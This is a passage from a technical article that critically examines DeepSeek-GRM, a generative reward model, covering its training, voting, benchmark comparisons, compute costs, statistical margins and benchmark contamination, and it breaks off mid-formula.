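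The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 items. Here the reward model is itself the model being trained, and a simple rule supplies its reward. Let $j$ be the response that the label marks as best. A judgement earns

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } n \ge 2 \text{ and } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \ne j \\ +1 & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ and } S_1 \text{ equals the labeled score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

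Suppose the first of three responses is the best. Scores of 10, 1 and 1 earn +1, and so do scores of 6, 5 and 5. Scores of 8, 8 and 3 earn −1, because a tie counts as a mistake. The reward depends only on whether the best response scores higher than the others, not on the size of its lead or the quality of the critique, so a correct judgement made for a bad reason still earns the full reward.

The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write several judgements of the same item and compares their rewards. If three out of four judgements earn +1 and the other earns −1, the average is 0.5, and training makes the three correct judgements more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the item. To keep judgements in the right format, the team relied on a strong penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model rather than a separate format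 reward. This is the same kind of penalty that $\beta$ controls in RLHF, and it also helped prevent severe biases.

The public part of the training data includes MATH (a set of competition math problems) and four preference datasets: UltraFeedback, OffsetBias, Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2 and HelpSteer2-Preference. According to DeepSeek, the two training stages took about 35 hours in total on 128 Nvidia A100 chips.

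### Voting and the meta reward model

A single judgement depends on which principles the model happens to write. Voting@k reduces this dependence by adding up the scores from $k$ judgements:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{m=1}^{k} S_{i,m}$$

Here $S_{i,m}$ is the score that judgement $m$ gives response $i$. The team shuffled the responses before each judgement, so that a preference for whichever response came first would tend to cancel out. Here is an example with three judgements of two responses:

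| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement A | 7 | 6 |
| Judgement B | 4 | 8 |
| Judgement C | 8 | 6 |
| Sum of all three | 19 | 20 |
| Sum without Judgement B | 15 | 12 |

Response 2 wins by 20 to 19, although Response 1 scored higher in two of the three judgements. Judgement B decides the result because it has the widest gap. The reinforcement learning rule rewards a one-point gap as much as a four-point gap, so that stage doesn't directly teach the model to save wide gaps for clear cases. If Judgement B is based on a poor principle, its wide gap heavily distorts the total.

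The meta reward model is meant to catch such judgements. It is a scalar model that estimates how likely a judgement is to be correct. The team trained it on judgements marked right or wrong by the same rule as in reinforcement learning. Some came from the fine-tuning stage and others from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so that the training data would include the kinds of mistakes the meta reward model later had to catch. If it gives Judgement B the lowest rating and the program drops that judgement, Response 1 wins by 15 to 12.

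In the main results, the program kept the 16 best-rated of 32 judgements, which gave an average of 72.8 across the benchmarks. Keeping eight gave 72.7, and keeping only the best-rated one gave 71.5, slightly higher than the 71.0 from adding up all 32. Most of the benefit of drawing 32 judgements therefore came from having a second trained model choose among them, and much less came from the voting.

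### Which parts of the method mattered

Liu and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the method one at a time. The averages below cover the same four benchmarks as the main results: RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB.

| Version | Judgements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 69.9 |
| Without principles | 1 | 67.5 |
| Without the sampled judgements | 1 | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 68.8 |
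| Fine-tuning only, without the sampled judgements | 1 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning only, without general instruction data | 1 | 63.3 |
| Full method | 8 | 70.6 |
| Without principles | 8 | 68.0 |

Removing the principles lowered the score by 2.4 points with one judgement and by 2.6 with eight. The principles clearly improved the judgements but did little to increase the benefit of voting. Voting over eight judgements instead of using one added 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without.

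Removing the general instruction data, which had nothing to do with judging, lowered the score most. Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points after the full fine-tuning stage and 2.6 points when that stage left out the sampled judgements, so it could make up for much of the missing data. Among the sampled judgements, those written without a hint mattered more than those written with one, possibly because the hinted ones contained shortcuts.

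These differences are a few points at most, and the method has random elements, so the smaller ones may be due to chance. The gap of 0.1 between two of the versions, for example, doesn't show that either is better.

### Results against other reward models and LLM judges

To compare methods fairly, the team trained four other kinds of reward model at the same size: a Bradley-Terry model, one based on PairRM, one based on CLoud, and an LLM judge. The judge received SPCT training, including the principles, but chose between responses instead of scoring each one. The team took the scores for other developers' models from published results.

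| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| PairRM, 27B | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud, 27B | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| LLM judge, 27B | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
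| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron, 340B | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o, as LLM judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

For the single judgement in the table, the model picks the most probable word at each step (greedy decoding) instead of drawing at random. With one judgement, DeepSeek-GRM-27B has the best average of the five 27-billion-parameter models. But PairRM beats it on every benchmark except RMB, where DeepSeek-GRM-27B leads by 10.8 points. Without RMB, DeepSeek-GRM-27B's average would rank fourth of the five.

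GPT-4 labeled RMB in much the same way as DeepSeek-GRM judges, by setting criteria for each prompt and then rating the responses. Part of DeepSeek-GRM's lead may therefore come from this similarity. Some of the lead is probably real, since RMB includes everyday and harmful requests that the other benchmarks barely cover. Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that their model is less biased towards particular domains than scalar models. The scores support this for the Bradley-Terry model, which is the best of the five on both parts of PPE and the worst on RewardBench and RMB.

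The comparison with Nemotron, a larger reward model from another developer, tests the claim about dedicated reward models. DeepSeek-GRM-27B needs 32 votes to beat Nemotron's average score, and does so by half a point. The whole lead comes from the human-preference part of PPE, where it is 6.0 points ahead. It is 3.5 points behind on RewardBench and very slightly behind on the other two benchmarks. The claim is much stronger with the meta reward model, because DeepSeek-GRM-27B then beats Nemotron on three of the four benchmarks and trails by 1.6 points on RewardBench.

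However, Nemotron was not hard to match by then. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, averages 69.2 on the same four benchmarks, and InternLM2-20B-Reward averages 69.3. Both are smaller than DeepSeek-GRM-27B and within a point of its average with a single judgement.

How well DeepSeek-GRM-27B compares with larger, general-purpose LLM judges depends on the judge. With a single judgement, it roughly matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet (69.7) and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (69.4). GPT-4o averages 71.3, although that figure is disputed, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B exceeds it only when used with the meta reward model. It then leads by 5.6 points on correctness and 3.7 on RewardBench, ties on human preference and trails by 3.5 on RMB, whose labels may favour GPT-4o. The higher average requires both trained models, so anyone who downloads only the 27-billion-parameter model should not expect the same result.

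### The comparison with 236 and 671 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues asked whether it is better to sample more judgements from a small reward model or to train a larger one. They trained two larger generative reward models, from DeepSeek-V2.5 (236 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), and tested them only on RewardBench.

The paper's appendix shows that the larger models received less training. For every model above 27 billion parameters, the team skipped reinforcement learning and fine-tuned on 50,000 sampled judgements instead of 186,000. The larger models also produced a single greedy judgement per item, while the small model's result could combine several judgements by voting.

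| Model | Sampled judgements in fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Judgements per item | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, fine-tuning only | 186,000 | no | 1 | 84.5 |
| 27B | 186,000 | yes | 1 | 86.0 |
| 27B | 186,000 | yes | 32 | 88.5 |
| 27B with meta reward model | 186,000 | yes | 32 | 90.4 |
| 236B | 50,000 | no | 1 | 85.3 |
| 671B | 50,000 | no | 1 | 88.4 |

With 32 votes, the small model scored 88.5 and the largest scored 88.4. Chance alone moves a score by around 0.7 points on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, so "comparable" is the right word for these results. With the meta reward model, the small model led by 2 points, and the team reports that eight judgements were enough to put it ahead.

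When each model gave one judgement, the largest was ahead by 2.4 points despite its shorter training. The version of the 27-billion-parameter model in the first row of the table is a closer match in training, because it was also trained without reinforcement learning. It scored 3.9 points below the largest model, even though it was trained on more than three times as many sampled judgements.

Reinforcement learning raised the small model's RewardBench score by 1.5 points. The same gain would have given the 671-billion-parameter model a score of about 89.9 with one judgement, which is higher than the small model's score with 32 votes but lower than its score with the meta reward model. The larger model's actual gain could have been smaller, because a stronger model has less room to improve, or larger, because it may make better use of the training. DeepSeek says in its model card that, with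 32 judgements filtered by the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM "surpasses much larger GRMs with only inference-time scaling". But the small model had also received more training than the larger ones, and the meta reward model had to be trained too.

The comparison also used RewardBench, the benchmark where voting helped most. Going from one judgement to 32 added 2.5 points there, but only 0.6 or 0.7 on each of the other three benchmarks. If the largest model also led by about 2.4 points on those, 32 votes would have closed only about a quarter of the gap. Without scores for the larger models on PPE or RMB, the comparison can't show that the small model matches them as a generalist.

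Total parameter counts are also a poor guide to how different these models are. Gemma-2-27B uses all of its parameters for each token, whereas the two DeepSeek models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 21 billion active parameters for the 236-billion-parameter design and 37 billion for the 671-billion-parameter one. So the 236-billion-parameter model uses less compute per token than Gemma-2-27B, and the 671-billion-parameter model uses only about 1.4 times as much as Gemma. This makes it less surprising that the small model was competitive when it gave only one judgement, but it also means that 32 votes from it take many times the compute of one judgement from the largest model.

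The base models differed in more than size. DeepSeek-V3 is newer than the other two and was trained on different data. Some of its lead over the 236-billion-parameter model surely comes from better training, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding parameters.

The team also tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It did worse than the 236-billion-parameter reward model, and Liu and colleagues concluded that long reasoning does little to improve a generalist reward model. The evidence for this is weak. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on only 300 items from RewardBench, and with an accuracy near 85%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points. DeepSeek-R1 had also not been trained as a reward model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of long reasoning from the effect of that training.

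The results therefore give only limited support to the same-method claim, that a small reward model judges as well as a larger one trained in the same way. They show that extra judgements can make up for a model's smaller size on RewardBench when the larger model has had less training and judges only once. They better support the dedicated-model claim, because the small model with its meta reward model beat Nemotron on most of the benchmarks.

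### Where the model is weak

Liu and colleagues say that DeepSeek-GRM trails scalar models on tasks with checkable answers. On PPE's correctness part, where guessing gives 50, one judgement from DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 59.8, while the scalar Bradley-Terry model scored 66.7. Voting over 32 judgements, filtered by a second model, raised DeepSeek-GRM's score to 63.2, which was still lower. They suggest that a scalar model may pick up hidden features of correct solutions, while a generative model has to follow the reasoning well enough to find the mistake.

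The RewardBench section scores in *ReasonGRM* show the same weakness. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 94.1 on Chat but 83.8 on Reasoning. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model of the same size, scored 96.1 on Reasoning, though its developers may have trained it on data similar to the benchmark's. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, another generative reward model, scored 95.2 on Reasoning, so writing out a judgement doesn't seem to cause the weakness. RM-R1's overall RewardBench score of 91.4 is also above the 90.4 that DeepSeek-GRM-27B reached with 32 votes and the meta reward model.

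The model is also weak on tasks that depend on outside facts. It can't look anything up, so when it checks a date or a dosage, it relies on what it learned in training. DeepSeek suggests using a rule-based checker where a task allows one, and advises against relying on the model for final medical or legal decisions without human review.

The team also says that generative reward models are slow, which makes them harder to use in large-scale reinforcement learning, but argues that running around eight judgements in parallel would not add much delay. However, eight votes without the meta reward model averaged 70.6, level with Nemotron and below GPT-4o.

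For production use, DeepSeek's model card recommends DeepSeek-V3 over the small reward models, because of its larger scale and more recent training data.

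## Running both models on equal terms

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-GRM-27B themselves but took the scores of GPT-4o and other outside models from published results. An LLM judge's score depends on the evaluator's choices, such as the prompt, the order of the responses and how ties are handled, so two teams can get different scores from the same model on the same questions.

On the correctness part of PPE, two papers report scores about 10 points apart for the same models. DeepSeek's paper reports 57.6 for GPT-4o and 58.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a family of small scalar reward models, reports 67.1 and 69.2.

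### Where the conflicting scores come from

Frick and colleagues ran their LLM judges on PPE with two prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, tests in which an LLM judge compares chatbots.

| LLM judge | Human preference, AlpacaEval prompt | Human preference, Arena-Hard prompt | Correctness, AlpacaEval prompt | Correctness, Arena-Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 67.7 | not listed | not listed |
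| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3 | 67.3 | 59 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.8 | 66.5 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.3 | 64.3 | 59 | 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.0 | 63.0 | not listed | not listed |

DeepSeek's human-preference scores for GPT-4o and Claude (67.1 and 65.3) match the AlpacaEval column, and Skywork's (67.7 and 67.3) match the Arena-Hard column. DeepSeek's correctness score for Claude (58.8) also equals the average of Claude's five subject scores with the AlpacaEval prompt.

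The other three correctness figures are harder to trace. Claude's subject scores with the Arena-Hard prompt average 68.4, too far from Skywork's 69.2 for rounding to explain the difference. The correctness table in Frick and colleagues' paper includes GPT-4o-mini but not GPT-4o, so neither of GPT-4o's two figures, 57.6 and 67.1, comes from there. The prompt is still the most likely explanation for the 9.5-point gap between them, since switching to the Arena-Hard prompt raised Claude's score by about 10 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 7.

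Most of Claude's improvement was in mathematics, where its accuracy rose from 63% to 86%, and general knowledge, where it rose from 66% to 81%. Its scores for code and instruction following rose by only one or two points. This is probably because the standard Arena-Hard prompt requires the judge to write its own answer before comparing the responses, while AlpacaEval's requires an immediate verdict.

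The choice of prompt changes the main comparison with GPT-4o. With Skywork's PPE figures, GPT-4o's average over DeepSeek's four benchmarks is

$$\frac{86.7 + 67.7 + 67.1 + 73.8}{4} \approx 73.8$$

| Model | Average with DeepSeek's PPE figures | Average with Skywork's PPE figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 69.9 | 69.9 |
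| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes and meta reward model | 72.8 | 72.8 |

At its best, DeepSeek-GRM-27B then trails GPT-4o by a point instead of leading by 1.5, and only ties with Claude. This result doesn't depend much on the untraced 67.1. A correctness score of 62.9 would be enough to bring GPT-4o's average to 72.8, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored about 63 with the Arena-Hard prompt.

Neither prompt is better for every model. GPT-4o-mini beats Gemini 1.5 Flash on human preference by 3.5 points with the Arena-Hard prompt and loses to it by 2.3 with the AlpacaEval prompt.

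### Choices to fix before the comparison

These are some measured effects of running the same model in two ways, or of replacing it with a newer version:

| Choice | Model and test | First way | Second way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, PPE correctness | not shown: 59.8 | shown: 91.6 |
| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PPE correctness | AlpacaEval: 59 | Arena-Hard: 68 |
| Model version | Gemini 1.5 Pro, PPE human preference | version 001: 62.6 | version 002: 65.7 |
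| Temperature | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, average of four benchmarks | greedy decoding: 69.9 | one sample at temperature 0.5: 67.9 |
| Scoring format | DeepSeek-GRM-27B, RMB helpfulness lists | in pairs: 62.1 | all at once: 62.3 |

An evaluator can give every model the same prompt or give each model the prompt that suits it best. The second approach is fairer to a general-purpose model, because a trained reward model already has a prompt it learned to use. *S2J* (2025) took this approach, using different prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B when it tested them as LLM judges. The evaluator should choose the prompts on questions outside the benchmark, since picking the best of ten prompts on the benchmark raises the score partly by luck. If the evaluator gives one model a reference answer, the other must get it too.

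Some LLM judges favour whichever response comes first. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and picks the correct response both times in 60 pairs, once in 24 and never in 16. It would score about 72% with one random order per pair, but 60% under JudgeBench's rule, which requires both verdicts to be correct. A Bradley-Terry model scores the same under either rule. The evaluator should choose the rule that fits the intended use and also report the result under the other.

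**Ties.** Suppose a reward model that gives whole-number ratings gets 70 of 100 pairs right, gets 14 wrong and ties on 16. Its accuracy is 70% if ties count as errors, 78% if each tie earns half a point, and about 83% if the evaluator drops ties. Scalar models almost never tie, so counting ties as errors mainly lowers the accuracy of models that give whole-number ratings. Liu and colleagues shuffled the responses and took the first one with the highest score, which breaks ties at random. Giving half a point per tie produces the same result on average, without the added noise.

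**Temperature and number of samples.** Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and greedy decoding means a temperature of zero. The measured benefit of voting depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues reported that 32 votes raised DeepSeek-GRM-27B's average by 3.1 points, but their baseline was a single random sample. Compared with a single greedy judgement, which uses no more compute, the gain is 1.1 points. The larger model should also get several votes, or the evaluator should report how much more compute the small one used. Combining judges can help even when they are strong LLMs. Frick and colleagues' ensemble scored 68.6 on human preference, against 67.7 for the best single judge.

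The name "GPT-4o" covers several models. Frick and colleagues tested a version from August 2024, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues label the GPT-4o in their RMB results as a version from May 2024. The averages of 71.3 and 73.8 therefore probably each combine results from two versions instead of describing a single model that someone could run.

### When the scoring format may not explain the gap

Scalar reward models have no prompt to vary, but their published scores can conflict too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report a score of 71.8 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 79.7 for the same model in *Beyond Length Scaling*, which introduces the generative reward model Mix-GRM. They say they use pairwise accuracy, which may explain the higher score, since beating one wrong response is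 easier than beating three.

The arithmetic allows this. When the correct response fails to come first, it can still beat up to two of the three wrong ones. Leaving aside the Ties domain, a best-of-four score of 71.8 is therefore compatible with any pairwise score from 71.8 up to

$$71.8 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 28.2 = 90.6$$

However, other numbers in the same paper don't look like pairwise scores. Guessing gives 50% on pairs, but the RewardBench 2 instruction-following scores that Zhang and colleagues list are only about 24 to 40. They also count 1,865 items in RewardBench 2, which is its number of prompts, whereas for RM-Bench they count 11,943, which is nine comparisons for each of its 1,327 prompts. If they had also split RewardBench 2 into all its pairs, the count would be several thousand. The Skywork model is missing from their breakdown by task, so they may have scored it differently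 from the others.

The same model's scores on two other benchmarks also differ between the papers:

| Benchmark | Liu, Zeng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Does the format explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB | 66.6 | 74.4 | probably |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 72.4 | no |
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8 | 79.7 | possibly |

RMB has both pairs and lists. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that the model averages 58.7 on the lists and scores 66.6 overall. If the overall score weights pairs and lists equally, the model's average on pairs must be about 74.5, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues report. Both papers use pairs for RM-Bench, so the difference between their RM-Bench scores must have another cause. The lower score may contain a mistake, because this is the only model in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' RM-Bench breakdown that does worse on the easy comparisons than on the normal ones.

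The two papers give different RewardBench 2 scores for the Skywork model, 71.8 and 79.7. Mix-GRM scores 77.5, so which model ranks higher depends on which Skywork score is used. Because the Skywork model has open weights, rerunning it is better than choosing between the two papers.

### Recomputing the averages

Some errors are visible without running anything. RewardBench's overall score, without the older preference sets, is the plain average of four section scores. Liu and colleagues list all four for the Bradley-Terry and PairRM models that they trained as baselines:

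| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of the four | Overall score listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 27B | 96.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 81.7 |
| PairRM, 27B | 95.5 | 86.8 | 52.3 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 87.1 |

Either the overall scores or the section scores seem to have been swapped between the Bradley-Terry model and PairRM. If the overall scores were swapped, correcting them raises the Bradley-Terry model's average over the four benchmarks from 68.6 to 70.0 and lowers PairRM's from 69.0 to 67.6. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, at 69.9 with one judgement, would then no longer have the best average of the five 27-billion-parameter models. If the section scores were swapped, the published ranking stands.

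Liu, Zeng and colleagues copied a smaller error into their paper from DeepSeek's main table, which gives the model 69.0 on RMB with 32 votes. DeepSeek's appendix gives 69.7, and only that figure fits the published average of 71.0.

### Counting compute

Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. If a model with $N$ active parameters writes $k$ judgements of $T$ tokens each, the cost of writing them is about

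$$C \approx 2NTk$$

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, while Gemma-2-27B is dense, so all 27 billion of its parameters are active. If both models write judgements of the same length, 32 votes from the small model cost

$$\frac{32 \times 27}{1 \times 37} \approx 23$$

times as much compute as one judgement from the large model. Eight votes cost about 6 times as much, and even two cost more than one judgement from the large model.

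The meta reward model also has 27 billion parameters. If it reads the prompt, the responses and the finished judgement for each vote, it processes about as many tokens as the small model did. That roughly doubles the total compute, to about 47 times the large model's for 32 filtered votes and 12 times for eight.

Judgement length can reverse the result. Eight unfiltered votes would take less compute than one judgement from the large model if that judgement were more than about six times as long as each vote. This could happen with reasoning models, since Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more tokens per judgement than DeepSeek-GRM-27B. An evaluator should therefore count the tokens each model processes.

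A large scalar model may also use less compute than a small generative one, because it generates no text. Suppose a prompt with two responses takes 1,000 tokens and each judgement takes 500. A dense scalar model with 340 billion parameters processes a little over 1,000 tokens, since it processes the prompt once with each response. DeepSeek-GRM-27B with 32 votes processes 48,000 tokens, or 1,500 for each vote. If compute is estimated as tokens times parameters, the smaller model uses nearly four times as much. Reusing the prompt computation across votes would lower its total, but shuffling the responses before each judgement limits how much can be reused.

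The small model needs much less memory. At two bytes per parameter, its 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters available even though it uses few of them at a time, so DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which requires at least nine such chips. A group with only one or two chips can run the small model but not the large one, regardless of how much compute each one needs. The meta reward model needs another 54 gigabytes, unless the group loads the two models in turn.

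Using more total compute does not always add much delay. When a chip generates a single judgement, it spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and it can use each fetch for several judgements at once. Eight parallel votes can therefore take little longer than one, though the user has to wait for the longest of them. This helps most when the chip would otherwise have spare capacity. In reinforcement learning, where thousands of responses may need scores, there is little spare capacity, so total compute determines how long scoring takes.

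DeepSeek-GRM-27B only has to be trained once. Its two training stages used about 4,450 chip-hours, or 1.6 chip-seconds per judgement when spread over ten million judgements. Sampling judgements from DeepSeek-V2.5 for the training data and training the meta reward model took additional compute. A general-purpose model used as an LLM judge needs no such training, so it has the advantage when there are few responses to judge.

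A fair report would give each model's accuracy at equal numbers of judgements and at equal compute, and would state the memory each model needs, because no single number covers all of these.

### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions that its authors could have asked. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the 95% margin of error is about

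$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test | Items | Score | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 160 | 40% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's sample of RewardBench | 300 | 85% | 4.0 |
| RewardBench, all pairs pooled | 2,985 | 88.5% | 1.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 | 65% | 0.7 |

Malik and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model beat their 70-billion-parameter one by 2.5 points on precise instruction following, a difference of four prompts out of 160.

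Two features of these benchmarks make the true margins wider than the formula suggests. Overall scores usually give each section equal weight, so small sections add noise. For DeepSeek-GRM-27B with 32 votes, this raises the margin on RewardBench from 1.1 to about 1.2 points. Items can also be related. PPE's correctness part takes five pairs from each of 2,555 prompts, and a model that misinterprets a prompt may get all five wrong. At 60% accuracy, treating all 12,775 pairs as independent gives a margin of 0.8 points, while counting each prompt as one item gives 1.9. The true margin is somewhere in between, and an evaluator can estimate it by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random from the benchmark and recalculating the score.

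Training is another source of random variation in scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on three similarly drawn datasets, and the models' final scores differed by up to 0.6 points. A claim that one training method beats another by half a point therefore needs several training runs to support it.

### Comparing two models item by item

When two models answer the same questions, the margins of error for their separate scores exaggerate the uncertainty in the difference, because both models tend to get the easy items right and the hard ones wrong. A paired test uses only the items on which they disagree. Suppose that model A is the larger model, model B is the smaller one, and both judge 1,000 items:

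| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| A wrong | 45 | 155 |

Model A scores 80.0% and model B scores 78.5%. If the models were equally good, each of the 105 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

$$z = \frac{60 - 45}{\sqrt{60 + 45}} \approx 1.5$$

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the result is weak evidence that A is better.

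The 95% interval for the difference runs from B being 3.5 points worse to B being 0.5 points better, a margin of 2.0 points either way. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would have widened that margin to 3.6 points. Developers should therefore publish each model's verdict on every item, because evaluators can't run a paired test from averages alone.

### How close counts as a match

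The lack of a significant difference between two models does not show that they are equal. With few enough items, almost any two models will show no significant difference. A developer who wants to claim a match has to set an equivalence margin beforehand, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The claim holds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. If the claim is only that the small model is no worse, only the lower end of the interval has to lie within the margin.

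In the example above, B could be 3.5 points worse, so it fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with a margin of 4. But a 4-point margin may be too generous. Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model beat their 8-billion-parameter one by 3.3 points on average, so a 4-point margin could treat a typical effect of model size as no difference.

Measuring a small difference between two models requires a large benchmark. If two equally good models disagree on 10.5% of items, as in the example, an interval of ±2 points requires about 1,000 items, and an interval of ±1 point requires about 4,000.

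DeepSeek-GRM-27B with 32 votes scored 88.5 on RewardBench, and the 671-billion-parameter model scored 88.4. Without the verdicts on individual items, we have to treat the two scores as independent. The interval for the difference then runs from the small model being about 1.7 points worse to 1.9 points better, so the two match within 2 points. On the 456 pairs in the Chat Hard section, the scores are 81.8 and 82.9, and the margin of error for the difference is nearly 5 points, which is too wide to show a match within 2 points.

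A claim about generalist reward models needs an equivalence test in every domain. For domains with few items, the developer has to collect more or accept a wider margin and say so.

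## Checking for leaked test data and shortcuts

A reward model can score well on a benchmark because it judges well, because its training data contained the same questions (contamination), or because it relies on a shortcut such as preferring the longer answer. Contamination can bias a comparison between a small model and a large one in either direction. If only the small model has seen the questions, it may match the large one only on that benchmark, and if only the large model has seen them, the comparison understates how good the small one is.

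### How benchmark questions get into training data

Benchmarks and training sets often draw on the same sources. RewardBench includes prompts from LLMBar, an earlier test of LLM judges, and LLMBar took some of them from Alpaca, a popular training set. A developer who uses data derived from Alpaca can therefore train on RewardBench prompts without downloading RewardBench.

Test data can also leak in through synthetic data, which is less obvious. To make a Magpie dataset, researchers give a language model an empty chat template, and the model writes a user's request and then answers it. If the model memorised benchmark prompts during training, it may reproduce them as new requests.

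A benchmark can also influence a reward model through the model's training labels. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) took 73% of its preference pairs from Magpie datasets whose responses ArmoRM had scored. ArmoRM was near the top of RewardBench, and its training data overlapped with the benchmark.

A developer can also fit a benchmark without training on any of its questions, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores highest. If eight versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about half a point, the highest score will be about 0.7 points too high on average. In practice the versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect of one such choice is smaller, but developers make many such choices.

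The Skywork team compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. After releasing its models, it filtered the training data further, which raised its 27-billion-parameter model's score from 93.8 to 96.8. It didn't release the improved version, partly because it couldn't tell whether the gain came from better judgement or overfitting.

### The overlap in Skywork's first dataset

The best-documented case of contamination is in the same team's training data, Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, which contains 81,973 preference pairs. Models trained on it ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024. Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, then found that many of the dataset's prompts overlapped with the benchmark, as he describes in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*.

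Lambert's script flags two prompts if they share at least seven consecutive words. It found 673 matches for RewardBench prompts, of which 530 were in mathematics and code. Some were obvious copies, such as a long prompt for a guessing game about the user's personality. Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained that model on some of the prompts.

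Skywork then released a corrected version, v0.2, and renamed the original v0.1. According to Skywork's model card, the correction removed 4,957 pairs, all from Magpie Ultra. That is 6% of the dataset. The Skywork team also ran the script on two other popular datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts that overlap | Matches for RewardBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
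| Skywork 80K, v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 | 445 | 460 |

The corrected version, v0.2, still overlaps with RewardBench, with 460 matches. The script searches each source within the dataset separately and adds up the results, so it can count a RewardBench prompt more than once. Some matches are also probably stock phrases.

The team retrained both models on v0.2, and their RewardBench scores went up. Malik and colleagues later tested all four models on RewardBench 2:

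| Model | RewardBench, v0.1 | RewardBench, v0.2 | RewardBench 2, v0.1 | RewardBench 2, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 93.1 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 94.3 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

Scores rose on RewardBench and fell on RewardBench 2 after the leaked prompts were removed. If those prompts had inflated the original scores, removing them should have lowered the RewardBench scores and made little difference on RewardBench 2. Most of the observed changes are small enough to be due to chance. The Skywork team also tried removing every pair with a matching prompt, and the results were almost the same.

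One likely reason is that the script only checked for shared prompts. A reward model learns from preference labels, and the Magpie pairs had their own responses and labels. The team suspects that many of the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. An overlap count therefore shows that a model was exposed to a benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the model's score.

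To estimate the gain without retraining, an evaluator can score the model separately on the benchmark items that match its training data and on those that don't. The matched items may simply be easier, so the evaluator also needs a control model that never trained on them. If $a$ is the accuracy of the model under test and $c$ is that of the control, then

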